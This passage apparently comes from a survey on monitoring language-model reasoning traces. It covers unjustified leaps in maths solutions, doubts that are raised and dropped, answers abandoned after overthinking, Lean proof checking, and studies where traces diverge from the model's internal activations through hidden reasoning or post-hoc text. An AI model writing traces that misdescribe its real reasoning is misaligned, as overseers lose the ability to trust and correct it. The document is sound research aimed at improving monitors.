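2. Ben sells 9 boxes at £11 each and pays no fee.
3. Ben charges more per box, so the difference is 13.

Line 3 is an unjustified leap. Ben does charge more per box, and the difference in their takings is £13, but the first fact doesn't establish the second. If Ben had sold only 7 boxes, he would still have charged more per box, but he would have taken £77, which is £9 less than Ana.

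When a trace leaves out Ana's fee, a monitor can catch the error by solving the problem and comparing answers. That won't work here, because the monitor will also get 13. It has to judge whether the reason in line 3 supports the conclusion.

### Gaps that readers accept

All written reasoning leaves something out, so a monitor can't treat every gap as an error. Compare three ways of writing the last line:

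- "Ana keeps 86 and Ben keeps 99, so the difference is 13." This leaves out a routine subtraction for brevity.
- "Ana takes 96 and Ben takes 99, so with the fee the difference is 13." This has a gap that a reader can fill. Ana is already £3 behind, and the fee puts her another £10 behind.
- "Ben charges more per box, so the difference is 13." This does not follow. A reader can still work out 13 from the problem, but only by ignoring the stated reason and using a different one.

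The size of the gap a reader can fill depends on what the reader knows. A child learning subtraction might need to see 99 − 86, while an accountant would probably accept the line about the fee without it. In a research paper, "by a standard argument" can replace a page of routine work or hide a mistake, and perhaps only a specialist can tell which.

Researchers therefore have to choose a standard before they can count leaps. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) told their model judge not to penalise steps that an expert mathematician or an advanced AI model could follow. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a stricter standard in *Right Is Not Enough*, counting a solution as sound only if every step followed from the problem and the earlier steps, with no logical gaps.

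Even with a shared standard, annotators disagree about individual cases. In *StepGap* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people labelled 181 steps from a model that answered questions by searching for documents. One of the labels was "missing bridge", for a step whose evidence is relevant but doesn't yet establish the claim. Overall agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.704, and lower for missing bridges. This fits the suggestion from the research on human error that leaps would cause the most disagreement among reviewers, but the set contained only nine missing bridges.

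### Illogical shortcuts in hard maths problems

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for leaps in six models' solutions to problems from the Putnam, a difficult maths competition for undergraduates. Their method had four stages:

1. They chose 215 problems whose answers are hard to guess and kept only the solutions with the right answer.
2. A model split each solution into steps and picked out those that the answer relied on.
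3. A judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step. These included whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction, whether it made the answer easier to reach, and whether the solution later retracted it or admitted the fault.
4. One of the researchers reviewed every solution that the judge had flagged.

One problem is to find every positive whole number n for which the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found a solution for n = 1, then tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It wrote "After careful examination of the constraints" and concluded that there are no solutions for any n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but its working contains no such examination. In another problem, the same model used a formula that works only when the terms shrink and gave the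 sum 2 + 4 + 8 + … as −2. It still ended with the correct fraction, 17/21.

| Model | Right answers | Right answers with a confirmed shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 172 | 2 | 1.2% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 115 | 1 | 0.9% |

The published rates for the last two models are 8.7% and 2.4%, but the paper seems to have divided each model's count by the other's number of right answers. The table corrects this. With either set of figures, each developer's reasoning model had a lower rate than its ordinary model. The counts are small, all six models are now old, and the researchers describe the rates as lower bounds.

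The models were probably not just writing reasoning to fit answers they had memorised. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still took shortcuts on problems from the 2024 exam, which was held after the models' training data ended, and a reviewer confirmed 14 of the 17 shortcuts the judge flagged.

Shortcuts were also common in solutions with wrong answers. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try each of its 13 affected problems twice more. Of the 26 new solutions, 17 contained a shortcut, and only five of those reached the right answer. A count based only on right answers would have missed the other 12.

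### Asking about the same step separately

Arcuschin and colleagues also gave each model its own solutions in a new chat and asked it to judge the steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet called at least one step clearly illogical in all 13 of its solutions with a confirmed shortcut. With thinking turned on, it did so in all five, and DeepSeek R1 did so in both of its solutions. The weaker models did worse, and Qwen 72B flagged a step in only three of its ten. The researchers take this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their logical errors.

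The false alarms weaken that conclusion. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also flagged 40 of its other 56 solutions, or 71%. If it had flagged solutions at random at that rate, it would have caught all 13 only about 1% of the time, so its flags contained some information. But a version of the same model had already picked out the confirmed shortcuts, which made agreement more likely. Among individual steps, it caught 17 of 21 shortcuts, but only 16% of the steps it flagged were confirmed shortcuts. Some of the rest may have been real flaws, since the researcher reviewed only the solutions that had met the original judge's criteria.

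When proofs are machine-checked, no human or model has to decide which steps are valid. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) evaluated 24 models on proofs in a very simple formal language, in which a program can identify the first real error. Models often wrote invalid steps that they rejected when shown the same inference on its own. Even leading models did this.

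A monitor could use this by extracting a claim and its stated reason and having a judge check whether the claim follows from the reason. For the stall trace, the prompt would be, "Ben charges more per box than Ana. Does it follow that the difference in what they keep is £13?" The judge doesn't have the other figures, so it can't calculate the £13 and approve the step just because the answer is right. Finding the premises is easy in a formal proof because each step identifies them. In an ordinary trace, the monitor first has to work out which earlier lines a step relies on, and if it misses one, a sound step will look like a jump.

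### Right answers with unsound solutions

Guo and colleagues used human graders to measure how often a right answer comes with invalid reasoning. They collected solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B to olympiad-style problems. Mathematics graduate students with competition experience graded the reasoning, using reference solutions, and each label went through three rounds of review. For the 146 problems with a definite final answer, the results were:

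| Source of problems | Problems | Right answers | Right answers with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 31 | 13 | 0 |
| OpenMathReasoning, a public training dataset | 56 | 52 | 30 |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 |

The models answered 80.1% of the problems correctly, but only half of the right answers had sound reasoning. Most of the faults were leaps of some kind. The graders classified 59.8% of the flawed solutions as logical fallacies and 34.1% as guesses, such as assuming that a pattern seen in a few examples always holds. Calculation errors and two other categories made up the remaining 6%.

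DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, yet Arcuschin and colleagues found shortcuts in only 1.2% of its correct answers. The studies used different problems, but their standards for counting errors probably explain much of the gap. Arcuschin and colleagues counted a step only if it was obviously invalid, the answer relied on it, and the model never retracted it, while Guo and colleagues counted any solution with a step that didn't follow. A published rate of unjustified leaps therefore means little unless the reader knows how the study defined them.

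### How well model graders find the gaps

Guo and colleagues also tested whether models could identify the flawed solutions. They had the models judge solutions as a whole and step by step, each with and without a list of error types to look for. The table gives each judge's F1 score for finding the flawed solutions.

| Judge | Whole solution | Whole solution, with list | Step by step | Step by step, with list |
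|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9% | 66.7% | 57.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8% | 77.1% | 71.6% | 82.6% |
| o1-mini | 60.8% | 65.2% | 68.6% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9% | 82.8% | 73.7% | 83.4% |

The list helped three of the four judges more than checking each step separately did. Park and colleagues similarly found that defining the error types greatly improved detection of planted omissions.

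These scores overstate the judges' skill because so many of the solutions were flawed. If a share w of the solutions is flawed, a judge that flags every solution has an F1 of 2w / (1 + w). Among the 146 problems in the earlier table, 88 solutions (60%) had unsound reasoning, so flagging everything would score about 75%. The published scores also cover proof problems, so the comparison is only approximate, but several of the judges may have done no better than that.

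Ji and colleagues found the same problem in their tests. Two of their checkers flagged about 95% of all steps and scored 91.4% on a measure of whether they found any gap in each question with a wrong answer. Their balanced accuracy on individual steps, the average of the detection rate and the share of sound steps passed, was 50%, the same as guessing.

Studies from 2026 use stronger judges. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models as judges of olympiad-level proofs that people had marked from 0 to 7. Specialised prompts raised the smaller models' balanced accuracy by up to 9.1% and brought one, Qwen3.5-35B, level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. As with Guo's list of error types, telling the judges what to look for partly made up for the smaller models' weaker ability.

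A reference solution can help even more. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) gave judges a correct solution to compare with each proof. The best cheap open models then agreed with the correct pass-or-fail verdict about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. In a similar earlier study without reference solutions, cheap judges were about 10% less accurate than the best models. With a reference, a judge probably doesn't have to work out how to fill each gap, but a monitor reading new reasoning will rarely have one.

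Both 2026 studies score the verdict on a whole proof. A judge can correctly reject a proof by objecting to a harmless line while missing the real gap, so these results don't measure how often models locate a leap.

### What happens when a model can run code

A model that can run programs can also reach a right answer without justifying it, by testing many cases and assuming that the pattern continues. That assumption can be wrong. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so a program that stopped at 39 would find no counterexample, but n = 40 gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

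*From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) tested seven models with and without a tool for running Python on 1,000 competition problems for which code is useful but not sufficient. The tool raised average accuracy from 37.8% to 43.3%. o4-mini gained the most, rising from 45.1% to 64.4%.

They then had GPT-5 rate the errors in solutions with right answers. With the tool, arithmetic errors became less common, as expected. But in nearly all cases, errors of logic, unsupported assumptions and invalid strategies became more common, and the share of solutions with no errors fell. This shift makes errors harder to monitor, because Zhang and colleagues found with their detection tool that logical errors are harder to catch than formal ones such as wrong sums.

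The overall effect on quality was modest. In direct comparisons, GPT-5 chose the solution written without the tool 52.4% of the time on average, but for o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 it more often chose the one written with the tool. GPT-5 generally chose the solution without the tool more often as the number of times the model had run code increased. This trend doesn't establish that running code causes the leaps, because harder problems may both need more code and be harder to prove.

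The researchers also read 10 solutions per model that their measures marked as high-risk, and found that 54.3% of these substituted computation for reasoning. Weaker models often signalled this with phrases such as "systematic checks show". Stronger models such as GPT-5 used the program's output without comment, so a monitor that searched for such phrases would miss their substitutions.

Adding a sentence to the prompt telling GPT-4.1 to treat code results only as hints and derive the solution mathematically improved its reasoning slightly. The judge preferred the new solutions in 52.7% of comparisons, but accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%. Training the model on pairs of good and bad examples worked better. The judge preferred its solutions 58.2% of the time, and accuracy rose to 27.6%.

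### What a formal proof checker does with a leap

Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models can write mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from the definitions, the assumptions and what the author has already proved. Lean would reject a proof that gave only 11 > 8 as the reason why the difference is 13. The author would have to supply the calculation or use one of Lean's automated tools to find it. Lean also rejects gaps that an expert would readily fill, so checking a proof doesn't require judging how much a reader can work out.

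Lean's kernel is software and can have bugs. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents have been very effective at finding vulnerabilities in the kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several independent programs.

Lean doesn't check that the formal statement means what its author intended. If someone translated the stall problem and left out Ana's fee, Lean would accept a valid proof that the difference is £3. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the attempted statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but nobody could prove it. A mistranslated statement that is true and easy to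 prove is more dangerous, because Lean will accept the proof.

In advanced mathematics, even reading a formal statement can be a lot of work. According to Xena, a recent formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions.

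About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. The three it withdrew over a sign error did not. But for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code didn't state the paper's main result, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the whole argument.

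Formal checking is becoming more accessible. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. But checking a proof can still take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code, and the Xena post describes running out of memory while trying to check it and succeeding only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

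Most proofs still have no formal version, partly because Lean's library lacks many of the definitions that research mathematics needs. Lean also checks only the finished proof, not the trace that led to it, so a model can make several leaps in its trace, repair them while writing the formal proof, and end with a theorem that Lean accepts. Outside mathematics, there is often nothing to formalise. A trace about whether a customer deserves a refund may depend on what counts as "reasonable wear", and a proof checker can only work from the definition someone gives it.

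## What does it mean when a trace raises a doubt and drops it?

Suppose a trace of the market-stall problem leaves out Ana's fee but contains a doubt about it:

1. Ana takes 12 × 8 = 96.
2. Ben takes 9 × 11 = 99.
3. The difference is 99 − 96 = 3.
4. Wait, was there a fee? Anyway, the answer is 3.

The answer is wrong for the same reason as in the trace that never mentioned the fee, but here line 4 shows a monitor where to look. A monitor with only the trace can see that no later line answers the question raised there. A monitor that can also read the original problem can look up the fee and find that Ana pays £10, without solving the rest.

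The doubt does not prove there is an error. If neither stallholder paid a fee, line 4 would still be unresolved, but the answer would be right.

### Four patterns

Several different behaviours can look like a dropped doubt. Each of these endings to the stall trace gives the wrong answer, 3:

| Pattern | How the trace might end |
|---|---|
| A doubt never checked | "The difference is 3. Wait, was there a fee? Anyway, the answer is 3." |
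| A conflict found but left unresolved | "The difference is 3. Wait, with Ana's fee it would be 13. But I got 3 before, so the answer is 3." |
| A promising approach given up too early | "I could work out what each of them keeps. Alternatively, I could compare their prices: 11 − 8 = 3. The answer is 3." |
| A right answer given up after further reflection | "The difference is 13. Wait, Ben probably pays the fee too, so it's 89 − 86 = 3. The answer is 3." |

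When the model ignores the fee, it drops a doubt that was correct. When it decides that Ben pays too, it acts on a doubt that it should have dismissed. A monitor therefore can't assume that a trace is sound just because the model followed up its doubts.

### Doubts that the model never checks

Nobody seems to have measured how often models raise a doubt and never check it. The nearest evidence concerns traces that end in a guess. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested two small models on 6,828 multiple-choice science questions, with step-by-step reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning helped overall, but 1.05% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 7.50% of Hunyuan-7B's were wrong only when it was on. Some of these may be chance differences between runs. The paper lists five causes of these failures, including indecision, where the model considered several lines of reasoning, failed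 to settle on the most relevant one and sometimes guessed.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, measured how the chance of success changes during a trace. They cut traces at many points, had the model complete each partial trace 128 times, and counted the right answers. In one trace from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a long stretch of reasoning did not raise the chance of success. The model then gave an answer and remarked that the earlier reasoning did not support it.

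The researchers also looked at traces with right answers to AIME 2024 competition problems. The chance of success stayed near zero until very late in 20% of these traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B, 10% from Qwen3-0.6B and none from Qwen3-32B. The researchers link this pattern to guessing, which may therefore be rarer in larger models. A monitor can easily find a guess that is labelled as one in the trace, but many guesses probably aren't labelled.

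### Conflicts left unresolved

Questions with missing information provide better evidence, because the right response is to say that something is missing. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used a model judge, validated against human labels, to check whether each trace recognised that information was missing. They then checked whether the model still answered.

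Two open models at first declined to answer only 21.1% and 18.6% of these questions. After reinforcement learning on such questions, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking recognised the gap in 77.8% of cases but declined to answer in only 63.6%. For a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 64.7% and 52.7%. Each model therefore answered at least 18% of the questions in which it had recognised the gap.

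Gu and colleagues nearly eliminated this behaviour by training models to state whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it isn't. An explicit verdict should also make monitoring easier, since a simple program could compare it with what the model does next.

Models also leave conflicts between premises out of their final answers. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2025) describes a trace in which the model tried to reconcile contradictory information, repeating phrases such as "Wait, let me check again". The final answer did not mention the contradiction. Someone who read only the answer would not know that the model had chosen between two incompatible premises, but a monitor could detect this from the trace.

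Unresolved contradictions, which the Reasoning Jury taxonomy includes among its self-monitoring errors, also accompany wrong answers to ordinary questions. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks that require finding the best explanation for some evidence, such as a medical diagnosis. A model judge scored the traces on 13 measures. Unresolved contradictions were more common in traces that ended in wrong answers, starting from the first steps, before the model had settled on an explanation. Expressions of uncertainty and backtracking were also more common in those traces, but mainly around the middle.

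This result fits the prediction from research on human error that unresolved doubts tend to occur near errors, but it supports the prediction only indirectly, because the study compared final answers and not the steps just before a doubt. Harder cases may also produce more contradictions and more wrong answers. Salimi and colleagues did not systematically test how accurate their judge was.

### Promising approaches given up too early

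In *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "underthinking" for switching often between approaches without properly exploring the promising ones. They had a model divide traces from QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 into "thoughts", each pursuing one approach. Traces with wrong answers had 418% more switches than those with right answers and were 225% longer.

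In one trace with 25 thoughts, the first could have led to the right answer. The model abandoned it after 411 tokens, wrote about 7,270 more and then guessed. The researchers' underthinking score is the share of a wrong trace's tokens that come after its first promising thought, here 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. A wrong trace with no promising thought scores 0, because the model had nothing worth continuing.

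Wang and colleagues identified promising thoughts by showing each thought and the correct answer to two other models, and asking whether the thought could lead to that answer. By this test, over 70% of the wrong traces contained at least one promising thought. But the test also passed 18.2% of the incorrect thoughts in a validation set. If that rate applied independently to each thought, a trace with six incorrect thoughts would have a 70% chance of at least one passing. The true share of wrong traces with a promising thought could therefore be much lower.

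A second experiment gives better evidence that switching does some harm. The researchers lowered the probability of words such as "alternatively" during the first 600 tokens of each thought. This raised QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38.3% to 44.1%, but DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 73.8% to 74.8%. Asking DeepSeek-R1 to finish each idea before moving on lowered its accuracy to 72.4%.

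*SmartSwitch* (2025) found that underthinking was more common on harder problems and in wrong answers. Difficulty could explain much of the link with wrong answers, because a model may try more approaches when none of them is working.

In *SteadyThought*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested abandoned approaches by having the model finish them. They identified where the model switched approaches from phrases such as "another way" and from jumps in its uncertainty between steps. They then gave the model the question and one thought, and suppressed words such as "wait" and "but" so that it would continue in the same direction. If it reached the right answer, they counted the thought as promising. This is more direct than asking another model to judge the thought, but a model that could solve the problem anyway might succeed from a poor starting point.

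The researchers then trained four models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, to prefer the completed approaches to the original switches. Average accuracy rose by 1.85 to 4.00 percentage points, and the traces became 19% to 35% shorter. Accuracy also rose on programming problems, although all the training problems were mathematical. The consistent gains suggest that models give up some useful approaches, but most of their wrong answers must have other causes.

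A monitor can easily find where a trace switches approaches, but judging the switch is hard. The monitor may have to finish the abandoned approach to determine whether it would have worked, which can take as much work as solving the problem.

### Right answers given up after reflection

A model can also find the right answer and then reason its way to a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, call this harmful overthinking. They measured it as follows:

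1. The model writes a full trace, which the researchers divide at line breaks.
2. They cut the trace after each line, and also before the first one.
3. At each cut, they add a sentence saying that the answer has suddenly become clear, which forces the model to give one.
4. If the answer is right at any cut but wrong at the end of the full trace, they count the trace as harmful overthinking.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 reached the right answer but ended with a wrong one on 22.1% of questions, and InternS1 did so on 20.3%. On AIME 2025, both did so on 33.3%. If Qwen3 had always stopped at its first right answer, its accuracy on GPQA would have been 77.9% instead of 55.8%, but knowing where to stop requires the answer key.

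These rates probably overstate how often a model abandons an answer it had worked out. GPQA has four options per question, and three independent guesses would include the right one 58% of the time. Guessing can't explain the AIME results, since those answers are whole numbers up to 999. But Qwen3 got 25% of the AIME problems right before it wrote any reasoning, so it may have remembered some answers from training. AIME 2025 also has only 30 problems, which makes the AIME rates imprecise.

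To find out what went wrong, Caldarella and colleagues located the last cut at which the model still gave the right answer. The text after that cut must contain whatever changed the answer. In the stall trace, the cut comes after "The difference is 13", and the remaining text begins with the false claim about Ben's fee.

They applied this method to 4,842 traces from five models that answer questions about images. A model judge compared each full trace with the part up to its last correct point, and classified the new error as visual, logical or a miscalculation. Miscalculations were not the most common type for any model on any of the six benchmarks. In one logical error, the model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then changed its answer to herring, despite stating in its explanation that herring would increase. A monitor could find that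 contradiction in the text.

Stopping a model once its answer had stayed the same for five steps raised the harmful overthinking rate from 10.1% to 18.4% and lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%. A stable answer can be wrong, and some models would have corrected it later.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found a similar problem outside maths and science, in questions about what other people believe. Longer deliberation was associated with more failures, and ambiguity could trigger self-correction that made the answer worse.

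A forced test may reveal a right answer that the model never writes down, and a monitor reading the trace would then see no change. *Know When to Stop* (2026) uses a narrower definition, answer drift, in which the trace states the right answer and then ends with a different one. A program can find such cases by searching for phrases such as "the answer is" and comparing the answers it finds with a key. Without a key, it can detect that the stated answer changed, but not whether the change was a mistake.

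### Are most reflections just a habit?

If models write "wait" mostly out of habit, a monitor that flagged every doubt would raise many false alarms. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, tested whether reflections change the answer. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems. They used a language model to find each place where a trace reached a possible answer, and people who checked a sample judged 94% of the extractions correct. They counted the text between two successive answers as a reflection.

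Over 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and for most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Training on traces with more reflections improved two other models, but almost entirely by making their first answers better.

These results seem to conflict with the high rates of harmful overthinking because the two studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues counted changes between answers the model had written, while Caldarella and colleagues made the model answer at points throughout the trace, including before it had proposed an answer.

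A reflection that leaves the answer unchanged isn't necessarily harmless. The figure of over 90% includes reflections that confirm a wrong answer as well as those that confirm a right one. In the stall trace, "Wait, was there a fee? Anyway, the answer is 3" would count as confirmation, although a monitor should flag it. The result shows that reflections rarely repair errors, but it does not give the false-alarm rate of a monitor that flags them.

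Models can also keep a wrong answer when new evidence arrives. In one test by Salimi and colleagues, models received evidence about a cyberattack in stages and named the likely attacker after each stage. In 78.5% of 400 runs, they named the same attacker throughout. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong.

Real changes of approach tend to accompany wrong answers. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) used GPT-4o to look for them in over a million traces, mostly from small models, and found them in 6.31%. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14.4% of traces with a change of approach and 32.7% of those without one. Adjusting for the problem and other factors shrank the gap from about 18 percentage points to 8, so much of it was probably due to the difficulty of the problems.

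Reconsidering can still help when something outside the model prompts it. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro ran the models again with an added instruction to reconsider, and accuracy on maths rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The reruns corrected 50,574 wrong answers but also changed 23,500 right answers to wrong ones. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) restarted a model's reasoning with "Wait" after each answer. In some cases the model's success rate rose from under 5% to nearly 100% within a few rounds, while in others it fell or stayed the same.

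A monitor also can't rely on particular words to find reflections. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) counts reflections using a list of words that includes "but", "however" and "check". However, "but" can also introduce a correct step, as in "Ana takes 96, but she pays a £10 fee". *ReflCtrl* (2025), which also uses keywords, classified 33% to 40% of two small models' reasoning on grade-school maths as reflection, which is far too much for a monitor to flag.

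How reflections are counted can reverse a result. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* found that keyword counts rose with problem difficulty, but Kang and colleagues found fewer reflections on hard problems. They count only text after the first answer as reflection, and that answer comes later in a trace when the problem is hard.

The position of a doubt in the trace may help separate real reconsideration from habit. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracks the probability of the answer through the trace and distinguishes a "wait" before this probability jumps from one after it. A "wait" before the jump usually extends or reconsiders the reasoning, while one after it usually rechecks a result that the model has already settled on internally. Telling the two apart requires the model's output probabilities.

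### What a monitor could check instead

Instead of flagging every doubt, a monitor could use each one as a prompt to check something specific:

1. Identify what the doubt is about, such as whether anyone pays a fee.
2. Look for a later step that recalculates the doubted quantity or looks it up in the problem.
3. Check whether the trace still contains two values for the same quantity, such as 3 and 13, without a reason for choosing one.
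4. If the trace gives a reason for changing a value, compare that reason with the problem.

No published experiment seems to have tested this proposed procedure as a whole, but researchers have used models for parts of it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) had a model judge whether each paragraph of a response expressed doubt about an unstated condition, which is a narrow version of the first check. Salimi and colleagues' judge looked for unresolved contradictions, as in the third check.

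In the stall problem, the second check would catch the unanswered question about the fee. The third would catch the trace that reaches both 3 and 13 and keeps the earlier value for no good reason. The fourth would catch the trace that includes a fee for Ben, who pays none in the problem. None of them would reliably catch the switch to comparing prices, because that trace contains no question about a quantity and no second value for one.

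The second check must address the quantity in doubt. If a trace follows "Wait, was there a fee?" with "Let me double-check: 99 − 96 = 3", it repeats a correct subtraction and ignores the fee. A trace that continues with "96 − 10 = 86" resolves the doubt without saying so, and the monitor should let it pass.

Researchers could test the procedure by taking sound traces in which the model raises a real doubt and settles it, deleting the lines that settle it, and carrying the uncorrected value through to the answer. Running the monitor on the original traces would show how often it raises false alarms. The test would also need sound traces with harmless doubts that the model never settles, because these are most likely to mislead the monitor.

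## Which errors leave no mark in the text?

In the sound trace of the market-stall problem, Ana keeps £86, Ben keeps £99 and the difference is £13. A model might work out the answer as it writes those lines, or it might reach 13 before it writes anything and then produce lines that lead there. The text would be the same in both cases, so a reader couldn't tell which had happened.

An error can leave no mark in the text because a model does much of its computing without writing it out. To produce each token, it passes activations through dozens of layers, which can carry out several steps of a calculation that never appear in the trace. The steps that do appear need not match the ones the layers carried out.

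If the written steps are complete and valid, the answer is right even if the model reached it another way, and the only error is that the trace misdescribes how the model got there. When a trace leaves out work, the answer may be wrong. If a model writes only "The difference is 3", for example, a monitor has no step to check. In fields such as medicine, where evidence rarely proves a conclusion, a model could also write a plausible case for a wrong diagnosis it had already chosen.

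### Estimating when a model has settled on an answer

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares the text of each step with the model's activations at the end of that step. Nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters were tested on seven sets of questions covering maths, logic, planning and science.

A model normally converts only its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. A technique called the logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of the answer forming inside the model. At the end of each step, the researchers read off the probability of the correct answer. If it was above 0.3, they counted the model as having settled. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared anywhere in the text so far. Their agreement score is the share of steps at which the two match:

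agreement = (1/T) × the number of steps t at which [pₜ > 0.3] = aₜ

Here T is the number of steps and pₜ is the probability of the correct answer after step t. The bracket is 1 if the probability is above 0.3 and 0 if not, and aₜ is 1 if the answer has appeared in the text and 0 if not. Suppose the stall trace produced these probabilities:

| Step | Probability of 13 | Settled? | Is 13 in the text yet? | Match? |
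|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ana takes 96 | 0.10 | No | No | Yes |
| 2. After the fee she keeps 86 | 0.40 | Yes | No | No |
| 3. Ben takes 99 | 0.60 | Yes | No | No |
| 4. The difference is 13 | 0.95 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agreement score would be 50%, because the model settled two steps before it wrote the answer.

The average over all models and question sets was 61.9%. Scores varied more between tasks than between models. Task averages ranged from 27% on ProsQA, a planning test, to 78% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of knowledge questions, however, four models scored about 90% and the other five scored under 26%. The versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters were in the high group, but the version with 14 billion scored 19%. The models' reasoning probably doesn't differ that sharply, so the measure may depend on details such as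 how each model formats its answers.

The researchers also compared the logit lens with Patchscopes, another method of reading activations. The two agreed on about three-quarters of steps. In nearly all the others, only Patchscopes found the answer, so the logit lens may show the model settling on an answer later than it actually does.

### The five kinds of mismatch

Li and colleagues wrote five detectors, each for one kind of mismatch between the text and the activations. The detectors fired 168,302 times in total.

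| Kind of mismatch | What triggers the detector | Share of firings |
|---|---|---|
| Continued text after settling, which the paper calls "confabulated steps" | The text and the probability don't match, and the probability barely changes during the step | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | The probability jumps between two steps, but the text's status doesn't change | 19.9% |
| Contradiction | The text and the probability disagree strongly | 15.5% |
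| Silent correction | A run of mismatched steps ends in a match | 5.2% |
| Early settling | The probability locks onto the answer at least two steps before the text states it | 1.4% |

Two experiments suggest that much of the continued text contributes little to the answer. Replacing the text of steps that triggered only this detector hardly changed accuracy, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Cutting a trace at one of these steps also gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step. In 314 traces, the settled answer never changed during a step of this kind, but this result is less informative because the detector selects steps at which the probability hardly changes.

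Three model judges that saw only the text agreed on how to classify the mismatches. But they labelled 82% of the cases they inspected as early settling, while the detectors mostly classified mismatches as continued text. Agreement between judges therefore doesn't guarantee that their labels are right about the computation. The test gives no detection rate, because the judges classified known mismatches and didn't have to distinguish mismatched traces from sound ones.

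Training can change the mix of mismatches. Continued text made up 57.6% of firings in Qwen2.5-32B, but 37.4% in a model of the same architecture that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1. Contradictions made up 7.1% of firings in the first model and 28.9% in the second. A monitor tuned on one model's mismatches could therefore miss many of the other's.

### What the measure leaves out

In a sample of about 12,000 traces, 68.4% of the mismatched steps met the criteria for more than one of the five categories. The stall example would trigger the detectors for both early settling and silent correction, although it contains no error to correct. The category percentages therefore show how often each detector fired, not how often each cause occurred.

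The name "continued text after settling" may also be too strong. By the definition in the table, the detector can fire when the answer has appeared in the text but its probability stays low, which isn't settling. This could happen by accident. For example, if the answer to the stall problem were 10, the words "£10 fee" would count as stating it. Such accidental matches may partly explain why 85% of these firings occurred without early settling.

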